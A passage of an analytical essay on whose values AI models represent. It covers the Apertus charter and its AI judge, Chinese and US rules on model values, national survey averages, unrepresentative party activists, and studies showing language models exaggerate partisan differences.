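Qwen first labelled questions as ideologically controversial or not, to help determine where the charter would apply. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73% of the time. The volunteers, all from the two universities, were unanimous on only 52% of the items. After adding some prompts from other collections, the team had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 others. The charter judge scored only answers to the controversial prompts, which made up 16% of the total.

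Several language models then wrote answers to the controversial prompts, some as invented characters and others as a persona based on the charter. Qwen read each answer separately, along with the question and the whole charter, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. It then compared the five highest-rated answers in pairs. The team trained Apertus to favour the higher-ranked answers.

To check Qwen as a judge, the team had a model make good answers steadily worse, for example by adding wrong facts, typos and contradictions, and then tested whether Qwen could detect the decline. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it would weigh neutrality against the defence of basic rights as a Swiss person would. The charter's drafters left many such conflicts open, and Qwen's judgments settled them during training.

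In a May 2026 talk, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, one of the project's leaders said that Apertus learns its behaviour without direct human feedback and that the charter reflects "our current view on how AI models ought to behave" (Schlag, 2026). This more modest description seems fairer than "shared Swiss values". Schlag also complained in the slides that a few people behind closed doors decide how most models behave. A small team decided this for Apertus too, but it published the charter, the survey results and the judge's instructions, so outsiders can make criticisms like the ones above. The team also planned to open the charter to wider public revision, possibly through citizens' assemblies.

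### What the 2026 version changed

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. By then the Swiss AI Charter had been renamed the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The new name implies less, since a charter for Apertus only has to describe Apertus. But the standing instructions that LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, lists for Apertus 1.5 still tell the model to align with "Swiss constitutional values and democratic traditions".

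The training method changed more. In *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the judge, now a newer Qwen model, reads an answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to improve it. Apertus then calculates how likely each word of its answer would have been if it had seen that advice, and training moves it towards those probabilities. In effect, the model learns to answer as if it had already received the advice.

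This stage used 8,354 prompts about safety because they worked better than the alternatives the team tried, including a collection of conversations about values and controversies. The team also tried having Apertus, instead of Qwen, interpret the charter and criticise Apertus's answers. This did better by the charter's standard, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% with Qwen, but mathematics performance fell by about 3%, so the team kept Qwen.

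Only the smaller of the two released models, with 8 billion parameters, went through this stage. The team dropped the stage for the 70-billion-parameter model after it seemed to make that model worse at mathematics. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in how the two training runs split text into units.

Xu and colleagues also scored how closely each model followed the charter at each point in its training.

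| Charter alignment score | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before general preference training | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| After general preference training | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| After charter training | 66.7 | not in the released model |

General preference training rewarded qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness without reference to the charter, but it still raised both models' scores by more than 20 points. That was about twice the gain the smaller model got from charter training. The larger model had no charter training and still ended up with the higher score. The most likely explanation is that much of the charter describes good answers in general, so a better chatbot scores well even if it has learned no specifically Swiss values. A separate score for Article 7 would be more informative.

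Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model. This is an advantage over models whose makers keep their training objectives private, though it mostly helps people with the skill and hardware to retrain a model.

### Official doctrine in China

The Chinese government uses an official Communist Party list instead of working out what its citizens value. At its congress in 2012, the party announced twelve "core socialist values", which include prosperity, democracy, harmony, equality, patriotism and friendliness. Since August 2023, Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to uphold these values. The article also prohibits content that, for example, encourages people to overthrow the socialist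 system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

A value like "friendliness" would be hard to test, so compliance depends on a more detailed document. China's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of violating core socialist values. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

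Two further tests concern refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't pass by making a model that avoids politics altogether. The developer can run these tests itself or hire someone else to, and it submits the results when it registers the service with the authorities.

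The eight risks are all kinds of forbidden content. A model could pass by avoiding them, without showing any particular commitment to equality or harmony. In practice, the officials who decide what counts as harming the country's image and the company staff who try to predict those decisions have the most influence over the model's values.

The rule's stated standard is official doctrine, and the tests enforce it, so this is not capture. But it would be a mistake to describe a model that passes the tests as having "the values of the Chinese people". Many citizens may well share the party's values, but the procedure doesn't measure how many, and a citizen who disagrees cannot affect the result.

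Alibaba's public chatbots in China have to follow this rule. That is a reason to compare Qwen's scores on political questions with those of judges from other countries, which would take little work. The rule doesn't show that Qwen gave the Swiss charter a socialist slant, and most of the charter leaves little room for one.

### Neutrality in American government purchasing

The US federal government has tried to require AI with no ideology. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", is that models should put accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality".

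*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, repeats both points. Models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

Nearly everyone favours neutrality in the abstract, but people disagree about specific examples. The order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma, and it includes unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas it associates with DEI. Some Americans regard systemic racism as a well-supported finding and others regard it as a dogma, so they will disagree about which answers are neutral. The order's definition reflects the second view. A different administration could sincerely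 write a definition with the opposite examples. The guidance leaves DEI out of its statement of the principle, which makes it more even-handed but gives agencies less idea of what to look for.

The exception for judgments that users can find out about is easier to defend. It would allow a chatbot that openly gave a party's positions to people who asked for them. It might also allow a model that follows a published charter, if users could easily find the charter. The exception only requires openness about whose judgments the model contains, so nobody has to settle what is neutral.

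Vendors comply mostly by providing documents. ExecutiveGov lists what agencies should request from them, including an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model and its data, and a way for users to send feedback. Agencies that want more can ask about training and evaluations, but GovExec (2025) reports that they should avoid forcing vendors to hand over model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the guidance does not ban any particular model. It still describes the guidance as the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to that point, because the government buys so much that its terms can change how companies design their products.

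Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. In May, a letter from the Department of Energy (2026) applied the guidance to all new solicitations and orders for language models. Hickok (2026) objected on the legal website Lawfare that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. A vendor that evaluates its own model has a reason to find it neutral. It also has a reason to guess what the current administration means by "neutral", and that guess may influence models more than the written principle does.

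An elected president arguably has better authority to speak for the nation than a research team, and a government can reasonably decide what it wants to buy. But an election doesn't determine which answers are neutral. If supporters of both parties rated the same answers for bias, agencies would at least know whether people outside the administration saw them as neutral.

### The average citizen

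Academic researchers who want a model to have "Japanese" or "Brazilian" values have decades of international surveys to work from, but usually no charter or official doctrine. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on language models most often uses national borders to separate cultures, and names two popular sources of data about those cultures.

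The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede created the older one from more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM had collected from its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he scored 40 countries on four scales, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. IBM's staff were hardly typical of their countries, but Hofstede argued that people with the same employer and similar jobs make a good comparison because the remaining differences are more likely to come from nationality. That is a reasonable argument for using the scores to compare Brazil with Japan, but they are weaker evidence of what Brazilians value.

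The other source is the World Values Survey, which grew out of a European study in 1981. Its interviewers ask national samples, usually of more than 1,000 people per country, about subjects such as religion, family and politics. This measures a nation's values much better than asking the staff of one company does.

Both sources suit AI research because their results are public, numerical and cover many countries, and because a language model can answer the same multiple-choice questions as people. Researchers use these sources to audit models and sometimes to build them. In *CultureLLM* (2024), Li and colleagues trained models for nine cultures using 50 World Values Survey questions and reworded versions of them.

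An average describes a group well when its members are similar, but citizens of one country often aren't. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), by Taras, Steel and Kirkman, combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's scales and found that about 80% of the variation in people's values was within countries rather than between them.

The two invented parties have average positions of 4.9 and 3.19, which are far apart for a seven-point scale. But if we pool all 2,000 members, only 34% of the variation in their positions comes from the difference between the parties, and the other 66% comes from disagreement within them. By Taras and colleagues' estimate, nations are less distinct from one another than these two parties are.

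Suppose one country's average score on some value is one standard deviation above the international average, and another's is one standard deviation below it, using the standard deviation of the country averages. With an 80/20 split, and if people's scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the low-scoring country will score higher than a random person from the high-scoring country about 24% of the time. An AI that treated every user from these countries as a typical citizen would often be wrong about them.

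National averages are still informative. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012), Minkov and Hofstede used World Values Survey data to compare 299 regions in 28 countries. Regions overwhelmingly resembled other regions of the same country more than they resembled regions abroad. This is compatible with the 80% figure because a region's average hides the differences among its residents, so regions can group by country even when neighbours differ widely in their values.

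Averages favour people near the middle. If half of a country takes position 1 on a policy and the other half takes position 7, the average is 4, which nobody holds. Committed minorities don't gain from averaging as they might from other proxies, but an average may hide both their views and the fact that a country is divided.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues used a survey that asked people to describe in their own words which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. They sorted the answers from nine countries into categories. Architecture and physical spaces made up 32% of the items in Brazil and 56% in Japan. Food made up 14% in France and 1% in India.

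Open questions let people answer without choosing from a researcher's list, but they can also bring out stereotypes. One French respondent listed bread, wine, cheese, berets, striped tops, moustaches and a habit of complaining, although few Frenchmen wear a beret. When people describe what is important about their culture, some seem to name what is distinctive rather than what is typical. The study then combined the answers into one profile per country, so it too leaves out how much people within a country disagree.

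### The proxies compared

The table includes party programmes because wahl.chat relies on them. The third column gives the likely direction of the bias, because nobody has measured its size in most of these cases.

| Proxy | Who chose it | Members it favours | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election programme (wahl.chat) | The chatbot's developers | Party leaders and the people who draft programmes | Put ten of the questions to a random sample of party members |
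| Charter inspired by a constitution (Apertus) | The research team that built the model | People who share the drafters' reading of national tradition | Run the same survey in a neighbouring country, and ask residents to choose between conflicting clauses |
| Official doctrine (China) | The ruling party and its regulators | Party leaders and the officials who interpret the doctrine | Read the list of forbidden content to see which citizens' views it excludes |
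| Official neutrality (United States) | The president and the Office of Management and Budget | People who agree with the administration about what is ideological | Have supporters of both parties rate the same answers for bias |
| National survey average (Hofstede, World Values Survey) | Academic researchers | People near the average and, in Hofstede's data, IBM employees | Publish the spread of answers next to the average |

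## Are a group's most active and visible members typical of it?

A developer who promises to represent every member of a group equally will still hear more from some members than from others. John Stuart Mill described a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that the will of the people is in practice the will of their "most numerous or the most active part", and that the active part need not be a majority if it can pass for one. Mill was arguing for limits on what even an elected government may do to individuals, but his remark is also about whose views get heard.

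Suppose the invented party asks its 1,000 members to comment on the policy, and members who strongly favour it are more likely to reply.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share who reply | 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 16% |
| Replies | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 160 |

The 160 participants have an average position of 5.9, compared with 4.9 for the whole party. Members at position 7 send 37.5% of the replies but make up 10% of the membership. The difference arises because the 400 members at positions 3 and 4 didn't have much to say, not because anyone cheated or the party turned anyone away.

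I made these rates up for illustration. In a real party, the result would depend on how steeply participation rises with enthusiasm. If 16% of members at every position replied, the replies would average 4.9, the same as the party as a whole.

### Activists, voters and leaders

In 1973 the political scientist John May proposed a "law of curvilinear disparity", which holds that a party's voters are the most moderate, its activists are the most extreme (meaning only that they are farthest from the middle of the scale), and its top leaders fall somewhere in between. May attributed this to their different motives. Leaders want to keep their seats, so they have a reason to stay close to the voters. Activists are mostly volunteers who joined because they care about the cause, and they don't have to win elections.

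May's pattern has done poorly in tests, although it sounds very plausible. *Are Party Activists the Party Extremists?* (Narud and Skare, 1999) compared members of the Norwegian parliament, party members who took part in choosing candidates, and ordinary voters. All three groups placed themselves on five ten-point scales, covering left and right, private health care, farm subsidies, alcohol and the environment. With six parties and five scales, there were 30 cases to check, and May's pattern appeared in almost a third of them.

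More often, the leaders held the most extreme views, and the activists' views fell between those of the leaders and the voters. On farm subsidies, for example, the Progress Party's members of parliament were by far the most opposed, while its voters were near the middle. Narud and Skare found little sign that activists stood out on the issues most important to their party, such as alcohol for the Christian People's Party, though they had expected this. They suggest that voters may like parties to take a clear side, in which case leaders gain little by sounding moderate.

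*Fifty Shades of Green?* tested May's law with a single online survey of the French Green party's members, lapsed members and sympathisers. The results contradicted the law on every subject except democracy within the party.

May might still be right about what leaders do, rather than what they think. Springer's *Fixing May's Law?* points out that needing votes gives leaders a reason to campaign on moderate policies, but not to hold moderate opinions in private. In surveys of German party members from 1998, 2009 and 2017, May's pattern became one of the most common when Springer replaced the leaders' own views with their parties' official positions.

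This is a reason for developers of a party chatbot to keep the leaders' opinions separate from the party's programme, which may be closer to voters' views than the opinions of either leaders or activists. Based on most of these studies, interviewing a party's best-known politicians seems a bad way to find out what its supporters believe. Activists, at least, are usually more extreme than voters, and this is the part of May's law that matters most to a developer who relies on volunteers.

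### Participation in the United States

Some political activities attract extreme people much more than other activities do. Birkhead and Hershey, in *Assessing the Ideological Extremism of American Party Activists* (2018), used national election surveys from 2000 to 2012 to measure how extreme each party supporter was, based on answers on issues such as health insurance, abortion and affirmative action. They then estimated how much more likely the most extreme supporters were than the most moderate to take part in politics, holding constant things like income, education and race.

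| Activity | Extra chance for the most extreme supporters |
|---|---|
| Giving resources to a candidate | 39 percentage points |
| Trying to influence someone's vote | 21 points |
| Displaying a yard sign | 16 points |
| Working for a campaign or attending a rally | 4 points |

The 39-point difference is large, since moving from the lowest income category to the highest raised the chance of giving resources by only 19 points. But the 39-point figure compares people at the two ends of its scale, and most people are somewhere between them. "Resources" also includes time and campaign effort, not just money, which is hard to reconcile with the 4-point figure for campaign work. I suspect money accounts for most of the difference.

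The figures don't fit well with the idea that activities that take more trouble attract more extreme participants, since going to a rally is more trouble than putting up a sign. The issue also matters. People with extreme views on the social safety net were far more likely to donate than people with extreme views on abortion or race, so a party that listened to its donors might get a more distorted picture of its members' views on welfare than of their views on abortion.

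To apply these differences to the invented party, suppose again that 5% of members at positions 3 and 4 take part, and that the rate then rises in equal steps up to position 7. If the total rise is 39 points, the participants' average position is 5.7 and 24% of them are at position 7. If it is 4 points, their average is 5.1 and 14% are at position 7. The people at the party's rallies would therefore be much more typical of its members than its donors would.

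### Primary voters

In American primary elections, a minority of a party's supporters chooses its candidates. *On the Representativeness of Primary Electorates* (Sides, Tausanovitch and colleagues, 2020) combined official records of who had voted with five surveys from 2008 to 2014. It found that primary voters had much the same policy views and backgrounds as other voters in their party, whether or not a state let outsiders vote in the primary. The evidence is weak for the theory, common among journalists, that primaries cause polarisation because only zealots vote in them.

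Birkhead and Hershey disagree. They include voting in a primary among the activities that people with extreme views are more likely to take part in. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Their surveys rely on people's own reports of whether they voted, and comparing primary voters with everyone who supports a party brings in people who don't vote at all.

The choice of comparison group also helps to explain a more recent result. In 2024 the political scientist Laurel Harbridge-Yong surveyed people in California, Michigan and Nevada. Likely primary voters were more extreme than likely general-election voters, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do U.S. Elections Have a Primary Problem?* (2025). But general-election voters include many independents, who tend to be moderate, so primary voters could differ from the whole electorate without differing from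 others in their own party. For a party's AI, the comparison within the party is the relevant one, and it remains unsettled. Burden and Kim's *Differing Voter Criteria and Primary Polarization* notes that one earlier study found primary voters more extreme than people who vote only in general elections, and that nobody has fully explained why its result differs from that of Sides and colleagues.

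Burden and Kim suggest that primary voters have ordinary opinions but care more about them. They measured how well people's positions on issues predicted their vote for president, after accounting for party identification. In six national surveys between 1988 and 2020, positions on abortion and government spending predicted the choices of primary voters significantly better than those of other voters. Positions on health insurance and government aid to Black Americans also predicted primary voters' choices better, but those differences could have been due to chance.

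If primary voters hold the same positions as the party's other supporters but care more about them, a survey that recorded only positions would not show the difference, though a candidate who broke with the party on abortion would soon notice it. Whether an AI should give more weight to the views of people who care more is a separate question that depends on the standard its developer has promised.

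Participants also don't always push for what they most want. Fowler and Fu (2026) point out that primary voters who look ahead have a reason to nominate a moderate who can win. This may partly explain why there is little evidence that primaries systematically select more extreme politicians. The members who comment on the invented party's policy have no general election to worry about, so they don't have this reason to moderate their demands.

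### How people picture their own group

A developer could avoid relying on whichever members turn up by questioning a random sample, but would still have to choose between asking members what they think and asking them what the party thinks. Psychologists have reasons to expect different answers to the two questions.

Self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, says that people carry a mental picture of their group's ideal member, called a prototype. Hogg and Reid (2006), in *Social Identity, Self-Categorization, and the Communication of Group Norms*, describe group norms as prototypes that capture what is distinctive about a group, and that change with the context. In one version of the theory, the prototype is the position with the highest value of this ratio:

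average distance from members of the rival group / average distance from members of one's own group

A position scores well if it is far from the rivals but close to most people on one's own side. We can calculate the scores for the invented party and its rival, whose members average 3.19.

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from rivals | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 2.83 | 3.81 |
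| Average distance from own members | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 2.10 |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 1.03 | 2.12 | 2.18 | 1.81 |

Position 6 scores slightly higher than position 5, so the theory predicts that members will picture a typical member as keener on the policy than the average member is. Position 7 scores lower because it is too far from most of the party.

The prediction depends on where the rival party stands. If all its members were at position 7 instead, the best position would be 4, and the same 1,000 people would picture themselves as sceptics.

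Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, tested this kind of shift with groups that had to decide how much risk to take. They predicted that a group would become more cautious when facing a riskier rival, become riskier when facing a more cautious one, and not shift when it had rivals on both sides. We can't use predictions about risk to estimate how much a real party's image differs from its members. But if the same shift happens in parties, members could honestly describe their party differently depending on which opponent they had in mind.

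### How people picture political parties

Surveys have found that Americans have a poor idea of who supports their two main parties. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 people to estimate what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups associated with that party. The table compares their average guesses with the true percentages.

| Group | True share | Everyone's guess | Guess by the party's own supporters |
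|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: Black | 23.9 | 41.9 | 39.4 |
| Democrats: union members | 10.5 | 39.3 | 36.8 |
| Democrats: gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3 | 31.7 | 29.0 |
| Democrats: atheist or agnostic | 8.7 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Republicans: earn over $250,000 | 2.2 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Republicans: evangelical | 34.3 | 41.6 | 43.2 |
| Republicans: Southern | 35.7 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| Republicans: 65 or older | 21.3 | 39.1 | 38.3 |

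The last column is the most relevant here. Republicans thought that a third of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about one in 45 did. People were less accurate about the opposing party, but belonging to a party made them only a little more accurate about it. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed political news most closely had the most exaggerated beliefs.

Ahler and Sood explain this with a slightly different account of stereotypes, in which a group's most distinctive trait comes to stand for the whole group. People would then associate the invented party with position 7, because it is ten times as common there as in the rival party, even though only a tenth of members hold it. Language models may make the same mistake.

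Ahler and Sood tested some versions of the explanation that people are just bad at percentages, and the errors remained in every test. They paid a second set of respondents for accurate answers, made some respondents' percentages add up to 100, and told others how common each group was in the whole country.

A more serious version of the objection is that such mistakes come from how people estimate proportions in general, as Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*. As YouGov explains the idea, someone who suspects that a group is very small, but isn't sure, will sensibly move their guess towards 50%. People will then overestimate any small group, whatever they think of it. *The psychophysics of society* reports that this hedging accounts for most of the error in people's demographic estimates.

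Hedging fits much of the table, where the smallest groups have the largest errors and the guesses about Southerners are nearly right, but it doesn't fit every result. When Ahler and Sood asked people to divide the whole party into groups, respondents guessed that 19% of Republicans earned under $50,000 (41% did) and that 16% were under 40 (33% were). Hedging towards 50% should have pushed those guesses above the true figures. So the stereotypes are probably real, but the very large errors about rich Republicans and gay Democrats overstate how strong they are.

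More in Common's *The Perception Gap* (2019) surveyed 2,100 Americans about their own views and what they thought the other side believed. Democrats and Republicans thought almost twice as many of their opponents held "extreme" views as actually did. According to a CNN article by one of the researchers (2019), Republicans guessed that 52% of Democrats agreed that "most police are bad people", when 15% did. Democrats guessed that 49% of Republicans denied that racism exists, when 21% did.

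More in Common found that the strongest partisans on either side were the least accurate about their opponents' views, and that the politically disengaged were three times as accurate. People who posted about politics on social media were also less accurate than people who didn't. Anyone who learns about a party from its opponents' posts will therefore get much of their information from the people who understand it least.

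A later More in Common survey of 5,005 people suggests that the same thing happens with priorities. Many Americans thought that policies on gay and transgender people were among Democrats' top priorities, but Democrats ranked them fourteenth (Deseret News, 2024). Perhaps people assumed that Democrats cared so much about the issue because it clearly separates the parties.

More in Common accepts that other statements would have produced larger or smaller gaps. It also counted a view as extreme if the other party would see it that way, so its questions covered the views on which stereotypes are most likely to be wrong. The "almost twice" figure is therefore a poor guide to how people see a party in general.

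In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes* (2024), Dias, Lelkes and Pearl gave people 20 tokens, each representing one Democrat or Republican, and had them place the tokens along an 11-point scale for abortion, border control or gun control. The spread of the tokens showed how much people thought party members disagreed. Most earlier researchers had instead asked where the average party member stood, or what percentage held some view.

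With this method, people overestimated how extreme the average party member was about as often as they underestimated it. But they underestimated the spread of opinion by more than half, and they were nearly as wrong about their own party as about the other one. Paying them for accuracy didn't increase the disagreement they perceived.

This result counts against a strong reading of self-categorization theory, which predicts that people's picture of the whole party should shift away from its rival. The study covered only three issues, all well known, so people may still exaggerate the average on others. Even when people get the average right, they can overlook members with unusual views. Someone who got the invented party's average right but halved its spread might picture about 210 members at position 4, 680 at position 5 and 110 at position 6. That picture leaves out the 100 enthusiasts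 at position 7 and the 100 members who oppose the policy. A developer who asked a perfectly random sample of members what "the party" believes could miss those opponents even if some of them were in the sample, which is a good reason to ask members what they themselves believe.

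## Do language models mistake a group's most distinctive members for the group?

Surveying a party's members takes time and money, so a developer may prefer to ask a language model what the members think. The answer will depend on what the model learned about the party from text, much of it written by journalists, opponents and enthusiasts rather than ordinary members.

### How a rare answer comes to stand for a group

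Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer a precise account of how such pictures go wrong in people. They build on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge a group by whatever best tells it apart from others. Bordalo and colleagues score each trait or answer with a ratio:

distinctiveness = share of the group with that answer / share of a comparison group with that answer

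Answers with a high ratio come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. For example, people picture Floridians as old because people over 65 are the age group most overrepresented in Florida relative to the rest of the United States. But only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44.

The same calculation for the invented party and its rival gives these ratios.

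| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the party | 100 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Members of the rival party | 300 | 300 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Distinctiveness ratio | 0.3 | 1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 10 |

Position 7 has the highest ratio, which makes it the party's exemplar, although only 10% of members hold it. Position 4 is three times as common in the party, but it is equally common in the rival party, so it doesn't help distinguish the two. Unlike the ratio in self-categorization theory, which was highest for position 6, this ratio doesn't penalize a position for being far from most members.

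The theory doesn't specify how much extra weight people give to distinctive answers. One simple version multiplies each position's share by its ratio and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Someone who pictured the party this way would put 25% of its members at position 7 instead of 10%, and fewer than 1% at position 3. They would estimate the party's average at about 5.8 instead of 4.9.

The stereotype is partly true, since the party does favour the policy more than its rival does. According to Bordalo and colleagues, the worst errors occur when two groups are much alike and differ mainly in how often their members give rare answers.

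Like the prototype, the exemplar depends on the comparison group. Suppose people instead compare the party with a third one, which has 10 members at position 3, 100 at position 4, 200 at position 5, 300 at position 6 and 390 at position 7. The highest ratio is now at position 3, so the party's 100 opponents of the policy become its exemplar. Distinctive members are therefore not always the most enthusiastic ones. A prompt such as "You are Swiss" doesn't specify a comparison group, so the kind of Swiss person a model produces might depend on whether its training text mostly compared the Swiss with Germans or with Americans.

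In an experiment with ordinary objects, Bordalo and colleagues changed only the comparison group, and participants' estimates of the target group moved towards whatever had become distinctive. In two sets of American survey data, people exaggerated the average difference between Democrats and Republicans, and how much they exaggerated depended on how distinctive the parties' answers were. Dias and colleagues' results are less favourable to the theory, because their participants did not generally exaggerate the average.

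### Testing the theory on language models

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for the same mistake. The researchers used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves and both parties on scales for subjects such as health insurance and defence spending. They asked six models, all now old, to place each party on these scales, and compared the models' answers with where the party's supporters placed themselves. They also used a questionnaire about moral values that 716 Democrats and Republicans had answered.

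They measured exaggeration with one number, here called g:

predicted average = (1 + g) × group's own average − g × rival's average

If g is 0, the prediction is correct. If g is 1, it overshoots by the full distance between the two groups.

| Who made the prediction | Average g, political survey | Standard deviation across questions | Average g, moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 0.44 | 1.16 | no data |
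| Llama3-8b | 0.59 | 2.19 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Llama2-70b | 0.86 | 1.74 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 1.66 | 1.03 | 0.45 |

Every model exaggerated more than people did on the political survey. The invented party's members average 4.9 and the rival's average 3.19, so a g of 0.44 would put the party at about 5.7. GPT-4's g of 0.89 would put it at about 6.4, more in favour than 900 of its 1,000 members. A g of 1.66 would put it at 7.7, which is off the scale, so these average values of g can't apply to every pair of parties.

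They don't apply to every question either, as the large standard deviations suggest. Calculating g means dividing by the gap between the parties, so a modest error produces a huge g where the parties nearly agree. On women's rights, for example, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56. People placed the Republican Party at 3.74, which gave a g of more than 3, and this one question accounts for about three-quarters of the human average. The median across the ten questions is a fairer summary. It is about 0.1 for people, 0.7 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-3.5, so the difference between people and these models is larger than the averages suggest.

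Llama3-8b was an exception on the moral questionnaire, where it made the parties look more alike than they were (its g was negative). It did not do this consistently, as its standard deviation was 2.18.

Two questions give some evidence that distinctiveness causes the exaggeration. On the scale from liberal to conservative, position 6 was both the most common answer among Republicans and the most distinctive. On defence spending, the most common answer was 4 but the most distinctive was 6. If models lean towards distinctive answers, they should overshoot more on defence spending, and all four models compared did. GPT-4 placed Republicans 0.89 points too high on the first question and 1.36 on the second. For GPT-3.5, the errors were 0.89 and 2.01. Two questions are too few to establish this, but the invented party resembles the defence question, because its most common positions are 4 and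 5 and its exemplar is 7.

A more basic weakness of the study is that supporters placed themselves on the scales, while the models placed the party. A model that put the Republican Party at its official line might be right about the party but wrong about its voters. The human predictions are a closer comparison, because the people who made them also placed the party, but they were describing the parties of their own time. The survey data run from 1948 to 2020, and a model asked about the Republican Party presumably describes the recent one. If the parties have moved apart over the decades, some of the models' apparent exaggeration comes from comparing different periods.

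Jeoung and colleagues also tried to correct the models by explaining the mistake before asking the question, asking for reasons, or asking for a revised answer. They report that these prompts can reduce stereotyping. On the political survey, GPT-4's average score on their measure fell from 115 to between 25 and 33. Real survey answers scored 18.

This improvement may not be real. The researchers add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so the score depends on how many answers they collect. On four of the ten questions, the explanation cut GPT-4's score by a factor of 3.5. Exactly this drop would occur if GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, with or without the explanation, and the researchers collected twenty answers without it and only five with it, because (20 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 3.5. For Llama3-8b, the explanation raised the average score from 11 to 17. Developers should test a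 warning in the prompt before relying on it.

### Simulated members in 2026

In newer research, models answer as individual members of a group, which is closer to what a persona prompt does. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) described each real respondent from three American surveys to a model by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The model then answered the survey's questions as that person. The table shows results for the survey on which they tested all three models, with the human figure set to 1.

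| Compared with real respondents (= 1) | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

Qwen and Gemma showed the same pattern on the other two surveys. Across all the tests, the models made the gap between the parties 1.4 to 2.2 times its actual size. If a model exaggerates both parties equally, the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2g, so these results imply a g of about 0.2 to 0.6. That is lower than GPT-4's 0.89, but the surveys and the task were different, so this is only weak evidence that newer models have improved.

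If a model treated the invented parties as GPT-6.1-Sol treated Democrats and Republicans, and moved both averages outwards by the same amount, the party's average would rise from 4.9 to about 6, and the standard deviation of its members' positions would fall from 1.1 to under 0.5. Most simulated members would be at position 6, which only a fifth of real members hold, and almost none would be at positions 3 and 4, which 400 real members hold.

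The last row of the table shows that the simulated respondents' opinions were far more consistent across issues than real people's. Bang and colleagues compare them to "a population of ideologues". Most real people form opinions issue by issue, so knowing their view on climate policy does little to predict their view on veterans' health care. Political scientists have long found that consistent ideologies are concentrated among people who follow politics closely, so a developer who uses these personas to represent all of a party's members will tend to give its most politically engaged members too much weight.

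GPT-6.1-Sol had the worst results, but Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey. It also answered all 14 questions for each person at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. The open models answered one question at a time and had the same faults, so the format can't fully explain them.

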